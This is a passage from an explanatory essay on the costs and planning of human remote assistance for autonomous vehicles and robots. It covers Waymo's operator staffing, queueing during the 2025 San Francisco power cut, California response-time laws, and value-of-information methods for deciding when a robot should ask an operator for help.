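Many planners assign the same cost to every request. This is a fair approximation when requests are rare and the operator is moderately busy, but it is inaccurate when requests come in bursts, because each one can make the next answers slower or worse. In a hypothetical shift, an operator has 20 more questions to answer, and each wrong answer costs $40. If a trivial question distracts the operator enough to lower the chance of a right answer by 0.1 percentage points on each of the 20, it adds 20 × 0.001 × $40 = $0.80 to the expected losses, more than the $0.50 that a minute of the operator's time costs at $30 an hour. A drop in accuracy this small would be very hard to notice.

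To account for this, a planner has to include the operator's condition in its description of the state, along with variables such as the robot's position. The condition is hidden, so the planner must infer it from what the operator does.

Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, built a planner of this kind. Eleven students supervised a simulated robot arm that fetched objects from shelves while they used a mouse to keep a cursor inside a moving ball. For each object, the robot either tried alone or asked the student to steer the arm with a joystick. Students could also interrupt an attempt they didn't trust. After each object, they rated their trust in the robot on an 11-point scale, and the researchers used the students' tracking scores to estimate how engaged they were in the ball task.

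From these data the researchers fitted a model in which trust fades by 8 per cent with each object and then goes up or down according to what happened:

new trust = 0.92 × old trust + effect of the latest event

Each success added about 0.8 to trust, and each failure took away about 0.4. Asking for help added 0.26 on an easy object and 0.52 on a hard one, where something blocked the arm's path. Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude that asking can repair trust, but this holds only when trust is fairly low, because higher trust fades more. A request on a hard object raises trust from 5 to 5.12 but lowers it from 7 to 6.96.

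In three of the four conditions compared, students also tracked the ball slightly better, by about 2 percentage points, when the robot asked for help than when it worked alone. This is probably because the robot stopped and waited after asking, so students could finish with the ball before helping. When it worked alone, they had to watch it. A request that can wait may therefore take less attention than an attempt that someone has to watch.

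The scoring gave 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, deducted 4 when it failed, and gave 1 when it asked for help. The robot succeeded with hard objects 75 per cent of the time, so an uninterrupted attempt averaged 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points, more than the 1 point for asking. A planner that considered one object at a time would therefore never ask, and the researchers used that policy for comparison. Their own planner considered five objects ahead. It never asked for help with easy objects, but did with hard ones when the student seemed to be neglecting the ball or trust was low. It estimated neglect and trust from the student's interruptions and tracking scores, without asking for ratings.

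Five new participants tried both policies. The median score was 65.75 with the new planner and 57 with the one that never asked for help, and interruptions fell from 23 to 16. The sample is very small, and the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from tracking trust and engagement. A simpler robot that asked for help with a fixed share of the hard objects might have done just as well.

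## Money: paying operators to stand by

A company pays operators both to answer requests and to stand by. The cost of answering grows with the number of requests and the time each one takes. The cost of standing by depends on how long the company will let a vehicle wait and how many vehicles may need help at once.

### Waymo's wage bill per ride

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time. Its fleet of 3,000 vehicles was providing over 400,000 rides and driving over four million miles a week. That is one agent for every 43 vehicles. Over a week:

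70 agents × 168 hours = 11,760 agent-hours = 705,600 agent-minutes

705,600 agent-minutes / 400,000 rides = about 1.8 agent-minutes per ride

705,600 × 60 agent-seconds / 4,000,000 miles = about 11 agent-seconds per mile

None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey's inquiry stated a wage, so any estimate in dollars requires an assumption about labor costs. If keeping one agent on duty costs $30 an hour, including paid breaks, leave and payroll taxes, Waymo would spend about $353,000 a week, which is 88 cents per ride or 9 cents per mile. But about half of the agents work in the Philippines, where wages are much lower. If an hour there cost $8, the total would fall to 56 cents per ride.

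The share of the 88 cents that pays for answering requests depends on how often the cars request help, which Waymo doesn't disclose. If each ride led to one request that took an agent 20 seconds, agents would be busy 19 per cent of the time. Answering would cost 17 cents per ride, and standing by would cost the other 71. With three such requests per ride, answering would cost 50 cents and standing by 38. The total would be the same either way, because Waymo would be paying the same 70 people.

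The 70 agents also do work that has little to do with driving. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, some requests are simple checks on whether a car is occupied or clean, and a specialised Event Response Team deals with collisions, the police and towing. The ratio may have changed since February. By August, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo's expansion covered 15 American cities, up from six in the letter.

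In the same letter, Waymo declined to give its operator-to-vehicle ratios, calling them confidential, although the two totals it did give are enough to calculate the fleet-wide average. The ratio for one city at one hour would be more useful. Waymo records requests by city and time of day, so it has the data to plan staffing at that level. It also says that better software has "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, but doesn't say by how much.

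Motional, another of the seven companies, disclosed that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 per cent now. This is good evidence that its cars have improved at getting around obstacles relative to the other situations that lead to remote interactions, but it doesn't show whether remote interactions have become less frequent overall.

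### More than four employees for one seat

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 / 40 = 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, even if nobody takes a break. The companies' shift patterns give a more realistic number. The table assumes five shifts a week per person at Tesla and May Mobility, and uses the average of three and a half from Aurora's published rota.

| Company | Shift | Hours per employee per week | Employees per round-the-clock seat |
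|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, including breaks | 42 | 4.0, before breaks |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours at the desk | 37.5 | 4.5 |
| May Mobility | 6 hours 55 minutes at the desk | 34.6 | 4.9 |

May Mobility gives each agent ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. Its agents work only in the daytime, so its figure applies these break rules to a hypothetical company that runs all night.

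If holidays, illness and training kept employees away for a tenth of their shifts, each seat would need 5 employees instead of 4.5, and Waymo's 70 seats would need about 350 people. Five employees who each earn $20 an hour for 40 hours cost $4,000 a week, or about $24 for each hour the seat is staffed, before payroll taxes, supervisors and equipment. A $20 wage therefore leads to a cost fairly close to the $30 assumed above.

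New staff also cost money before they answer anything. Motional's training takes about 60 days, and Waymo's agents have to recertify every six months.

These costs are highest per vehicle in small fleets. Staffing one seat around the clock at $30 an hour costs about $263,000 a year. A company with one vehicle would spend the full amount on that vehicle, while a company with Waymo's ratio would spend about $6,100 per vehicle.

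### Why pooling helps

A large fleet gains again because its operators can share one queue. Under the same assumptions as the earlier formula for a single operator, the average wait for n operators is:

average wait = chance that all n are busy / (n × (1 − utilisation)) × average time to deal with one request

With one operator at 90 per cent utilisation, the average wait is 0.9 / (1 × 0.1) = 9 times the length of a request.

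Now suppose that ten operators share the requests of ten such fleets, so that each is still busy 90 per cent of the time. The Erlang C formula gives a 0.67 chance that all ten are busy at once, so the average wait is 0.67 / (10 × 0.1) = 0.67 times the length of a request. Pooling shortens the wait because an operator is often free when a request arrives, and when all ten are busy, one of them will probably finish soon. For requests that take 14 seconds, the average wait falls from about two minutes to about nine seconds.

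A company can use pooling to cut its wage bill instead of shortening waits. Without pooling, operators could match the pool's average wait only if each were busy no more than 40 per cent of the time, so the same work would need 23 operators instead of ten. Staffing the 13 extra seats around the clock at $30 an hour would cost about $3.4 million a year.

With 70 operators at 90 per cent utilisation, the average wait falls to 0.04 times the length of a request. Judging by waiting times alone, a big centre could therefore keep its staff this busy, but the usual workload limit of about 70 per cent, which is meant to protect operators' attention, still applies to each person.

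Waymo's agents return to a general pool after each request, but the software sends each request only to an agent certified for that type, and only the Event Response Team handles the most complex emergencies. The 70 agents therefore don't work as a single pool. A team of five at 90 per cent utilisation would have an average wait of 1.5 times the length of a request, and emergency work usually takes longer than confirming a lane.

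### The San Francisco power cut

The queueing formula holds only if requests arrive independently. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30 per cent of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request an agent's confirmation that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections for a response, adding to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

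Accounts differ on how many cars stopped. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably a count of stoppages, since Waymo ran only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages, based on data Waymo gave the state regulator. It says just over 800 cars entered the affected area, so each stopped about twice on average.

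As with the robot arms that might all fail together, the average load is a poor guide to the longest wait. If 800 cars need help at the same moment, for 30 seconds each, and all 70 agents are free, the agents can handle 140 requests a minute and the last cars wait about five and a half minutes. Yet the burst takes only 400 agent-minutes, or 0.4 per cent of what 70 agents provide in a day.

A car that is waiting for an answer doesn't cross another intersection and ask again, so the queue in this example can never exceed 800. Much longer waits would need a further cause, such as slower answers or fewer qualified agents. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which he has seen across the industry, could make delays spiral beyond what the staff shortage would cause. Some of the stalled cars were blocking others,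 so the order in which agents helped them may have mattered a great deal. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure.

These explanations are hard to test without data on how long the cars waited. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the company would not tell the state regulator how many cars had stalled. It later supplied the number of stoppages. According to SFCTA, Waymo still declined at a city hearing in March to disclose how long the cars had obstructed traffic, its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, or when it would have more capacity.

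Part of the cost fell on the city. Its emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and emergency crews moved at least two of them. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. Smith writes that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" driverless cars, and the 88 cents per ride does not include their time.

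### Staffing for bursts

*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models this problem for a driverless-car support centre. In the model, a car that needs help creates several jobs at once, because online workers respond to simulations of what the car might meet next. The centre sets its staffing level by the probability that the jobs in progress will exceed its capacity, rather than by the average load. According to the paper, requests in very quick succession can have much the same effect as a batch.

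When requests arrive in groups, a centre needs many more operators to handle the same total work. In a centre that averages 50 requests in progress and has enough operators to start each one immediately, the number in progress has a standard deviation of about 7 if requests arrive singly and at random. If they arrive in groups of ten, the standard deviation is about 17, under the usual assumption that the time each request takes is exponentially distributed. To cover the average plus two standard deviations, a manager needs about 64 operators for single requests and about 83 for groups.

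To answer 800 cars at once during a power cut, Waymo would need 730 more agents on duty around the clock. At $30 an hour, they would cost about $192 million a year, compared with about $18 million for the existing 70. Almost all of the added agents would be idle almost every day.

Preventing a burst of requests is cheaper than paying operators to stand by for one. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it began sending its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. According to Zoox's letter to the senator, the company tracks in real time how busy its operators are. When they are too busy, it can call in more staff, move work to another centre or limit the number of cars that could ask for help by making fewer robotaxis available. Taking cars off the road loses fares, but only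 while the operator shortage lasts.

Another option is to pay people to be on call. Some real-time crowdsourcing systems, which get answers from online workers within seconds, pay each worker a retainer: a small fee for staying reachable, with a further payment for each job. The worker can do something else until an alert comes. Suppose that a reserve operator gets $3 an hour for being on call and $60 an hour when working. The reserve is cheaper than a $30 seat as long as it works less than 45 per cent of the time:

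3 + 60 × share of time working < 30

Even at these invented rates, keeping 730 people permanently on call would cost about $19 million a year in retainers alone, more than doubling Waymo's wage bill. A smaller reserve would be easier to justify. The power cut lasted hours, so even people who took 20 minutes to log in could have cleared much of the backlog, though they would have been too late for the first cars.

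Untrained online workers couldn't fill these places. Waymo's agents must pass a test for each type of request, so a reserve would need the same training and regular practice. Physical rescue may suit casual labour better. One idea raised at the March hearing was for Waymo to use companies such as DoorDash, whose couriers are already out in the city, to help with stalled cars. Waymo would then pay for each rescue instead of paying a crew to stand by.

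### Legal minimums

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States, but California sets a maximum response time for emergencies. Since 1 July 2026, *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024) has required companies with driverless vehicles on public roads to run a telephone line for emergency officials that a remote operator answers within 30 seconds. Each vehicle must also have a voice link that lets nearby officials reach an operator within 30 seconds. If officials tell a company to keep its vehicles out of an area, it has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet. The voice-link rule doesn't apply to heavy commercial trucks. For the vehicles it covers, the state can't renew a company's permit or approve an expansion unless the company certifies that it complies.

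The act doesn't set a minimum number of staff, but a 30-second limit still creates a standby cost. If calls lasted five minutes on average and kept one person busy a tenth of the time, about 9 per cent of callers would wait longer than 30 seconds. With two people on the line, only about 0.4 per cent would, but each person would be busy just 5 per cent of the time. At $30 an hour, staffing the second position around the clock would cost the company $263,000 a year. Operators could handle ordinary requests between calls, as long as somebody was always free to answer the phone.

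SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that California's governor signed a further law, Senate Bill 1246, on 30 September 2026. Its requirements for stronger operator support begin in 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The law also allows fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. A company would have to avoid about 26 such fines a year to recover the cost of one extra round-the-clock operator seat. The fines alone therefore give it little reason to hire more operators, though it might do so to avoid losing its permit.

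An earlier draft of SB 1246 would have cost much more. In May, the bill required at least one remote operator for every five passenger vehicles at all times, and technicians at the scene of an accident within 20 minutes in 90 per cent of cases (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 1246*, 2026). If the one-to-five ratio applied to Waymo's whole fleet of 3,000, Waymo would need 600 operators on duty instead of 70. At $30 an hour, the wage cost per ride would rise from 88 cents to about $7.56.

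An inspector can check a fixed ratio of operators to cars by counting. But the ratio requires the same staff for a car that needs help ten times a day as for one that needs it once a month, so a company would save no wages by making its cars need less help. A limit on response time lets the company either hire more staff or reduce the number of requests, but an inspector needs records of every call to enforce it.

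### Freed minutes and saved wages

Waymo expects its staffing to change as its cars make fewer requests per mile. Fewer requests will lower the wage bill only if Waymo can schedule fewer operators, and the number it needs depends on the busiest periods. If the time saved is scattered through the day, the same number of operators will spend more of their shifts waiting.

A hospital simulation shows that wage savings can fall far short of the staff time freed. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, modelled porters who carry medicines, specimens and supplies, using 33,079 transport requests from a hospital in Freiburg, Germany. The smallest rota that kept late deliveries within set limits had two porters at night, eight in the day and seven in the evening, for a total of 136 staffed hours. These porters were busy only 47 per cent of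 the time, yet none of the rotas with 128 hours met the limits. The hospital in the model was paying porters to be available between requests, much as a remote assistance centre pays its operators to stand by.

Siwek and Świetlicka then added delivery robots to their model. Porters had to load the robots, receive the goods, coordinate trips, help with cleaning and deal with breakdowns, and the model put these jobs in the same queue as the porters' own deliveries. The averages below are for their main dispatch rule, with minutes given per 100 beds per day. Long breaks are idle periods of at least ten minutes between a porter's own deliveries.

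| | No robots | Two robots | Four robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porters' time supporting robots (minutes) | 0 | 56.4 | 100.1 |
| Porters' long breaks (minutes) | 2,068.3 | 2,056.8 | 2,052.7 |
| Late or incomplete deliveries | 6.60% | 6.98% | 7.42% |
| Late or incomplete urgent deliveries | 3.79% | 4.62% | 5.44% |

The robots took over some journeys, but when two robots were in use, the porters' long breaks shrank by 11.5 minutes and more deliveries were late. The breaks actually shrank by more than that, because the figure counts time spent supporting the robots as part of a break. The hospital couldn't have cut a porter's shift without missing more deadlines.

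These results depend heavily on assumptions. The Freiburg data did not include staffing, deadlines or what each delivery contained, so Siwek and Świetlicka had to assume these, as well as how much of a porter's time each robot needed. Their main rule sent a robot only when no porter was free, but a hospital trying to save wages might use robots differently. An updated version of the model included the walk to each pickup, and the robots still did not consistently improve service.

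The simulation separates three outcomes that a sales pitch could easily treat as one: a robot completes a delivery, a porter gains free time, and a patient gets more care. Free time becomes care only if it comes in a usable stretch, to somebody with the right skills, when a patient needs them. The hospital saves wages only if it can use that free time to roster fewer hours and still cope with its busiest periods.

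## When a request is worth its cost

A planner should send a request when the value of asking exceeds the per-request cost. The value of asking is the expected gain from acting on the operator's answer instead of on the system's own best guess, before subtracting any costs. Decision theorists have worked with this idea since the 1960s under the name "value of information". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to software agents that can put questions to their users:

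net value of asking = expected result with the answer − expected result without it − cost of the request

If no question has a net value above zero, the agent acts on what it already knows.

The delivery robot at the builders' barrier has a 0.9 chance of fitting through the gap, and by pushing on it would earn $5 or lose $40. Without help, that is still better than turning back for nothing:

0.9 × $5 − 0.1 × $40 = $0.50

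With a perfect answer, it would push on only when it fits and turn back otherwise:

0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $0 = $4.50

A perfect answer is therefore worth $4.00, and the robot should never pay more than that for help.

Now suppose the operator is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the robot fits. The robot earns $5 when the gap is wide enough and the operator says so, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It jams when the gap is too narrow and the operator wrongly approves it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In all other cases it turns back:

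0.81 × $5 − 0.01 × $40 = $3.65

The value of asking falls to $3.65 − $0.50 = $3.15. Of the 85 cents lost to the operator's mistakes, 45 come from giving up deliveries that would have succeeded and 40 from jams.

If a minute of the operator's time costs 50 cents and each minute of delay to the meal costs another 50 cents, a one-minute request to a free operator costs $1.00. Asking then leaves the robot $2.15 better off than continuing alone. If the robot first has to queue for a little over five minutes, the cost rises to $3.60 and asking leaves it 45 cents worse off. With a perfect operator, asking would still leave it 40 cents better off after that wait.

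### Answers that can't change the action

The same calculation gives different results when the robot starts with a different chance of fitting:

| Chance the robot fits | Best action without help | Value of a perfect answer | Value of an answer that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Turn back | $1.50 | $0 |
| 50% | Turn back | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| 80% | Turn back | $4.00 | $2.80 |
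| 90% | Push on | $4.00 | $3.15 |
| 96% | Push on | $1.60 | $0.96 |
| 99.9% | Push on | $0.04 | $0 |

The robot is most uncertain when its chance of fitting is 50 per cent, but the operator's answer is most valuable at about 89 per cent, where pushing on and turning back are equally good. At 30 per cent, the imperfect operator's "yes" would raise the chance only to 79 per cent, and the robot should still turn back. At 99.9 per cent, a "no" would lower the chance only to 99.1 per cent, and the robot should still push on. The answer has no value in either case because it wouldn't change what the robot does.

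This assumes the robot weighs the operator's answer against what it already knows. At 99.9 per cent, a robot that simply obeyed the operator would lose 46 cents on average by asking, even if the request were free.

*Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, by Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, describes an extreme case in which every action leads to the same place. A robot that asks the operator whenever it has low confidence in its choice may still ask in this case, although no answer could improve the result.

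Confidence also doesn't measure what is at stake. Dong and colleagues had language models play a guessing game in which naming the right animal earned 1 point and diagnosing the right disease earned 10, with the same penalty per question. A rule that stops at a fixed level of confidence applies the same threshold to both tasks. The agent that calculated net value kept asking about the disease for several more rounds.

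On this game, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 points per question, the net-value method scored 5.01. The best tuned alternative, which asked a fixed number of questions, scored 3.65. But at a penalty of 0.20 points per question, the net-value method scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. The method shouldn't lose points on average if its estimates are right, so the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

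*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage on household tasks with simulated users. The assistant asked a question only when it expected the answer to improve the result by more than the cost of asking. It satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for an assistant trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and asked roughly one-fifth as many questions.

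### Looking one question ahead

Expected Myopic Gain, the method that Cohn and colleagues propose, extends the calculation to a robot with a long series of actions ahead of it. The robot plans with a Markov decision process but is unsure of some entries, such as where an action will lead or how much reward a state will bring. It can ask the operator about one of these entries. For each possible answer, the planner updates its beliefs, finds the new best policy and calculates:

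gain = value of the new policy − value of the old policy, both under the updated beliefs

It then averages the gain over the possible answers, weighted by likelihood, and subtracts the cost of the question. The robot asks the question with the highest result, if that result is above zero.

Using the updated beliefs to evaluate both the old and new policies matters when the answer is bad news. Suppose a perfect operator tells the delivery robot that it won't fit. The answer is worth $40 because the old policy of pushing on would now lose $40, even though the robot's expected return falls from $0.50 to $0. An answer of "it fits" is worth nothing because the robot would have pushed on anyway. The average value is 0.1 × $40 + 0.9 × $0 = $4.00, the same as before.

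The planner is called "myopic" because it ignores anything it might learn beyond the answer to one question, though it does consider how that answer would affect all its later actions. Cohn and colleagues prove that this method selects the best question if the robot can ask exactly one question, in its present state, and never changes its policy again after hearing the answer.

The method was tested on two small problems. One was a grid of nine squares with a reward at the goal and penalties on two other squares. When the robot could ask where an action would lead, the question the method chose added 0.715 to the robot's expected reward on the grid. A random question added 0.382, and the best single question, picked with hindsight, added 0.740.

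The method can overvalue a question if the robot would learn something useful later anyway. In the other problem, a short tree of choices, the planner estimated that its question was worth 0.0212. When the robot unexpectedly received two further random pieces of information, the question's real contribution was only 0.0121. If asking had cost 0.015, the planner would have asked even though the cost exceeded the benefit. Similarly, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that asking first often brought no benefit when users could easily correct their assistant after it acted, though a jammed robot is much harder to correct.

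A planner that looks only one question ahead can also undervalue a question that is useful only together with another. When the delivery robot has a 30 per cent chance of fitting, one opinion from an operator who is right 90 per cent of the time is worth nothing to it. Two approvals from operators who make mistakes independently would raise the chance to 97 per cent. The option of getting both opinions is worth about 94 cents, but a planner that considers one question at a time would never ask the first. Cohn and colleagues did not see this problem in their own tests, where two questions chosen one after the other did about as well as the best fixed pair.

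A third problem is timing, because a robot that asks at the start may never reach the place it asked about. Cohn and colleagues tried having the robot wait to ask until the answer could affect its next action. On the grid, this raised the gain from 0.715 to 0.869 for questions about where actions lead. It made no difference for questions about rewards, because knowing where the penalties are helps the robot choose its route from the start.

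### Predicting whether the operator will be right

The operator was always right in these tests, but a request is worth less if the operator makes mistakes. In the delivery example, when the robot has a 90 per cent chance of fitting, each percentage point of operator accuracy is worth 8.5 cents, and a $1.00 request pays for itself only if the operator is right at least 65 per cent of the time. Accuracy may also vary from one picture to the next, since a person who can easily judge the gap from a clear picture may do little better than guess from a dark or blurred one.

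Cai and Mostofi (2016), in *Asking for Help with the Right Question by Predicting Human Visual Performance*, trained a neural network to predict how likely a person is to find someone in a particular image. For training data, they asked paid online workers to find the person in each image and recorded how often the workers succeeded. The network's error was about a tenth as large as the best earlier method's. For each place it has to search, a robot uses these predictions to choose between trusting its own vision, sending the image to an operator and driving closer for a better look.

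In three experiments on a university campus, the robot stood at a crossroads and had to find a person down each road, with at most one question for the operator:

| Crossroads | Average success, comparison method | Average success, with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First | 69% | 96% |
| Second | 71% | 100% |
| Third | 77% | 100% |

At the first crossroads, the comparison method sent the operator an image in which people had almost no chance of finding anyone. With the prediction, the robot drove to that site instead. At the other two crossroads, it drove to the site that was hard for people and asked the operator about the easy one. These three cases illustrate the method well but are too few to show how often it helps. Trained operators might also succeed on images that online workers get wrong, so a company would need to collect data from its own staff.

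Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, allow for unhelpful answers as well as wrong ones. In their simulation, a robot arm has failed at a task and must work out why before it tries again. If it chooses the right repair, the cost is 1. A wrong repair brings the total to 11, because the robot has to undo it and start over. A question costs 3, and the person gives the right cause 80 per cent of the time, no useful information 15 per cent of the time and a wrong cause 5 per cent of the time. If p is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are:

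cost of acting = 11 − 10p

cost of asking = 6 − 1.5p

Asking has a lower cost than not asking when p is below about 0.59. This threshold rises to 0.82 if a question costs 1 and falls to 0.24 if it costs 6. If a question costs 10, the robot should never ask.

Pathak and Krishna gave this choice to six fairly small open models that take images and text. None adjusted how often it asked according to the cost. Three asked nearly every time, whatever the cost, while another asked in only 19 to 29 per cent of cases, even when the cost was low. The models' stated confidence was not useful for deciding when to ask either. When the robot had dropped an object, one model always gave its confidence as 50 out of 100 and another always gave 100. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on each model's measured accuracy instead. They did not test the largest models, which may behave differently.

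A correct answer also helps less if the robot can't interpret it. When the simulated person described what happened in everyday words instead of naming a cause from the robot's list, one model's accuracy after asking fell from 79 to 54 per cent and another's from 77 to 48 per cent. The accuracy of two other models stayed about the same.

### The school bus in Austin

A Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus drove past it after a remote agent gave a wrong answer. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus was picking up children in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car, which was empty, sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent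 in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car then passed the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and there were no crashes.

The board has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't explain the agent's mistake. The agent was in Michigan, so the longer signal delay to Waymo's agents abroad can't have caused it.

All seven companies later told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their driving software would ignore dangerous advice, but in this case Waymo's software had followed it. Although the request took little of the agent's time, it led the car to replace a safe action with an illegal one.

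A planner could guard against this by combining the agent's answer with the car's sensor data. Suppose the software estimates an 80 per cent chance that the signals are active, and agents answer correctly 99 per cent of the time. After a "No", there is still about a 4 per cent chance that the signals are active and children may be boarding. That is far too high to justify driving past to save a minute, so the car should keep waiting or ask a second agent. Waymo has not published the probabilities its cars use.

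Waymo has had problems with school buses besides this one answer. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (November 2026) reported that the federal road safety regulator was examining whether a software update had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Remote agents may have had no part in many of them, so the number of violations does not measure how often agents are wrong.

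### Learning from past requests

If a designer doesn't know the probabilities, the robot can learn from experience when asking is worthwhile. In *Learning When to Ask for Help*, Igbinedion (2023) trained a robot to request help in simulated buildings when it was uncertain how to proceed. The robot reached its goal 52 per cent of the time alone. Success rose to 62 per cent when the helper made 13 per cent of the moves, 91 per cent when it made 30 per cent, and 96 per cent when it made 71 per cent. The last increase more than doubled the helper's share of the moves for five more successes per hundred attempts. But the helper was a program that always took the shortest path, so the robot had no chance to learn that people sometimes give poor help.

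*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) takes the quality of the help into account. The robot explores unfamiliar ground and can ask an operator to mark a point for it to drive to. A neural network takes in the robot's recent movements, the area it has explored, the time since its last request and maps of nearby obstacles. The network estimates the long-term reward from asking and from carrying on, and the robot chooses the option with the higher estimate. During training, the network also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an intervention would help.

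The researchers trained it on records of 134 simulated missions. The robot earned 1 point for each step on which it explored new ground and lost 1 when it didn't. A request that led to help and then to progress earned between 6 and 11 points, depending on the area gained. A request lost 1 point if the help brought no progress, or if nobody helped and the robot made progress anyway. This scoring discourages wasted requests but deducts nothing for the operator's time when the help works. The robot therefore learns when help is likely to be useful, but not whether it is worth the operator's time.

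In simulation, Jiang and colleagues compared the learned policy with three others. Under the first, a fixed rule, the robot requested help when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. Under the second, it requested help when the network predicted that it would make little progress alone and that help would be useful. The third was LinUCB, a standard learning method that considers only the immediate reward. With help modelled on novices, the robot explored 217 square metres under the learned policy, against 190, 205 and 206 under the others, respectively. With help modelled on experts, it explored 232, against 199, 219 and 224. The learned policy's lead over LinUCB was only 3 to 5 per cent, so simpler methods may achieve much of the improvement over the fixed rule.

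The researchers also replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help, which is good evidence that the help itself caused progress.

Twenty people, most of them novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors while checking photographs of objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions, one without requests, one with the fixed rule and one with the learned policy. They could intervene at any time. The averages were:

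| | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Seconds from request to recovery | none | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust rating | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy led to more exploration and a lower workload than either alternative, and the robot made fewer requests than under the fixed rule. The differences in recovery time and trust were not statistically significant. The robot still asked for help about once a minute, and more than a third of its requests did not lead to useful help.

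Jiang and colleagues also report that the robot explored 73 square metres per request with the learned policy and 50 with the fixed rule. These figures overstate the value of a request because they include ground the robot would have covered anyway. Compared with the sessions without requests, the learned policy gained about 109 square metres from 10.7 requests, or roughly 10 per request, while the fixed rule gained less than 2 per request. If a request costs $1.00, the learned policy's requests pay for themselves when a square metre of explored ground is worth more than about 10 cents. For the fixed rule, a square metre would have to be worth more than 60 cents.

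## Planning for operators who may be absent or slow

The value of asking, as calculated so far, assumes that an answer will come. If the operator may be busy, out of contact or gone for the day, the planner also has to estimate how long an answer will take and decide what the system should do if none arrives.

### How long to wait

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe the choice as one between transfer-of-control strategies, which set out in advance who gets to make a decision, in what order and for how long. In their notation, H(5)A means the system asks a human, waits up to five minutes and then decides for itself. A longer strategy might ask a second person if the first doesn't answer in time, or postpone the task to allow more time for a decision.

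If the system asks, waits until a deadline T and then acts alone, its expected utility is:

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q_operator − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_alone − W(T)]

Here p(t) describes how likely the answer is to arrive at time t, and S(T) is the chance that it has not arrived by T. Q_operator is the expected result of acting on the answer, Q_alone is the expected result of acting without it, and W(t) is the penalty for waiting until t. The first term covers cases where the operator answers by T, and the second covers the rest.

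Scerri and colleagues suggest finding the best deadline by differentiating this expression and setting the result to zero. If the two Q values stay constant, that gives:

[p(T) / S(T)] × (Q_operator − Q_alone) = rate at which W is rising at T

The fraction on the left is the rate at which answers arrive, given that none has come yet. The system should keep waiting while that rate, multiplied by the gain from an answer, exceeds the cost of waiting a little longer. The cost of the time already spent waiting cancels out, so the system should not wait longer just because it has already waited a long time.

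The delivery robot at the builders' barrier expects $3.65 with the operator's answer and $0.50 without it. After paying 50 cents for a minute of the operator's time, it gains $2.65 from an answer. Suppose answers take five minutes on average and arrive at a constant rate of one-fifth per minute. Suppose also that delay becomes more expensive as the meal goes cold, costing 5 cents times the square of the minutes waited. That is 5 cents after one minute, $1.25 after five and $5 after ten, and at time T the cost is rising by 10 × T cents a minute. The best deadline is then:

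1/5 × $2.65 = $0.10 × T, so T = 5.3 minutes

| Deadline | Chance of an answer in time | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0% | $0.50 |
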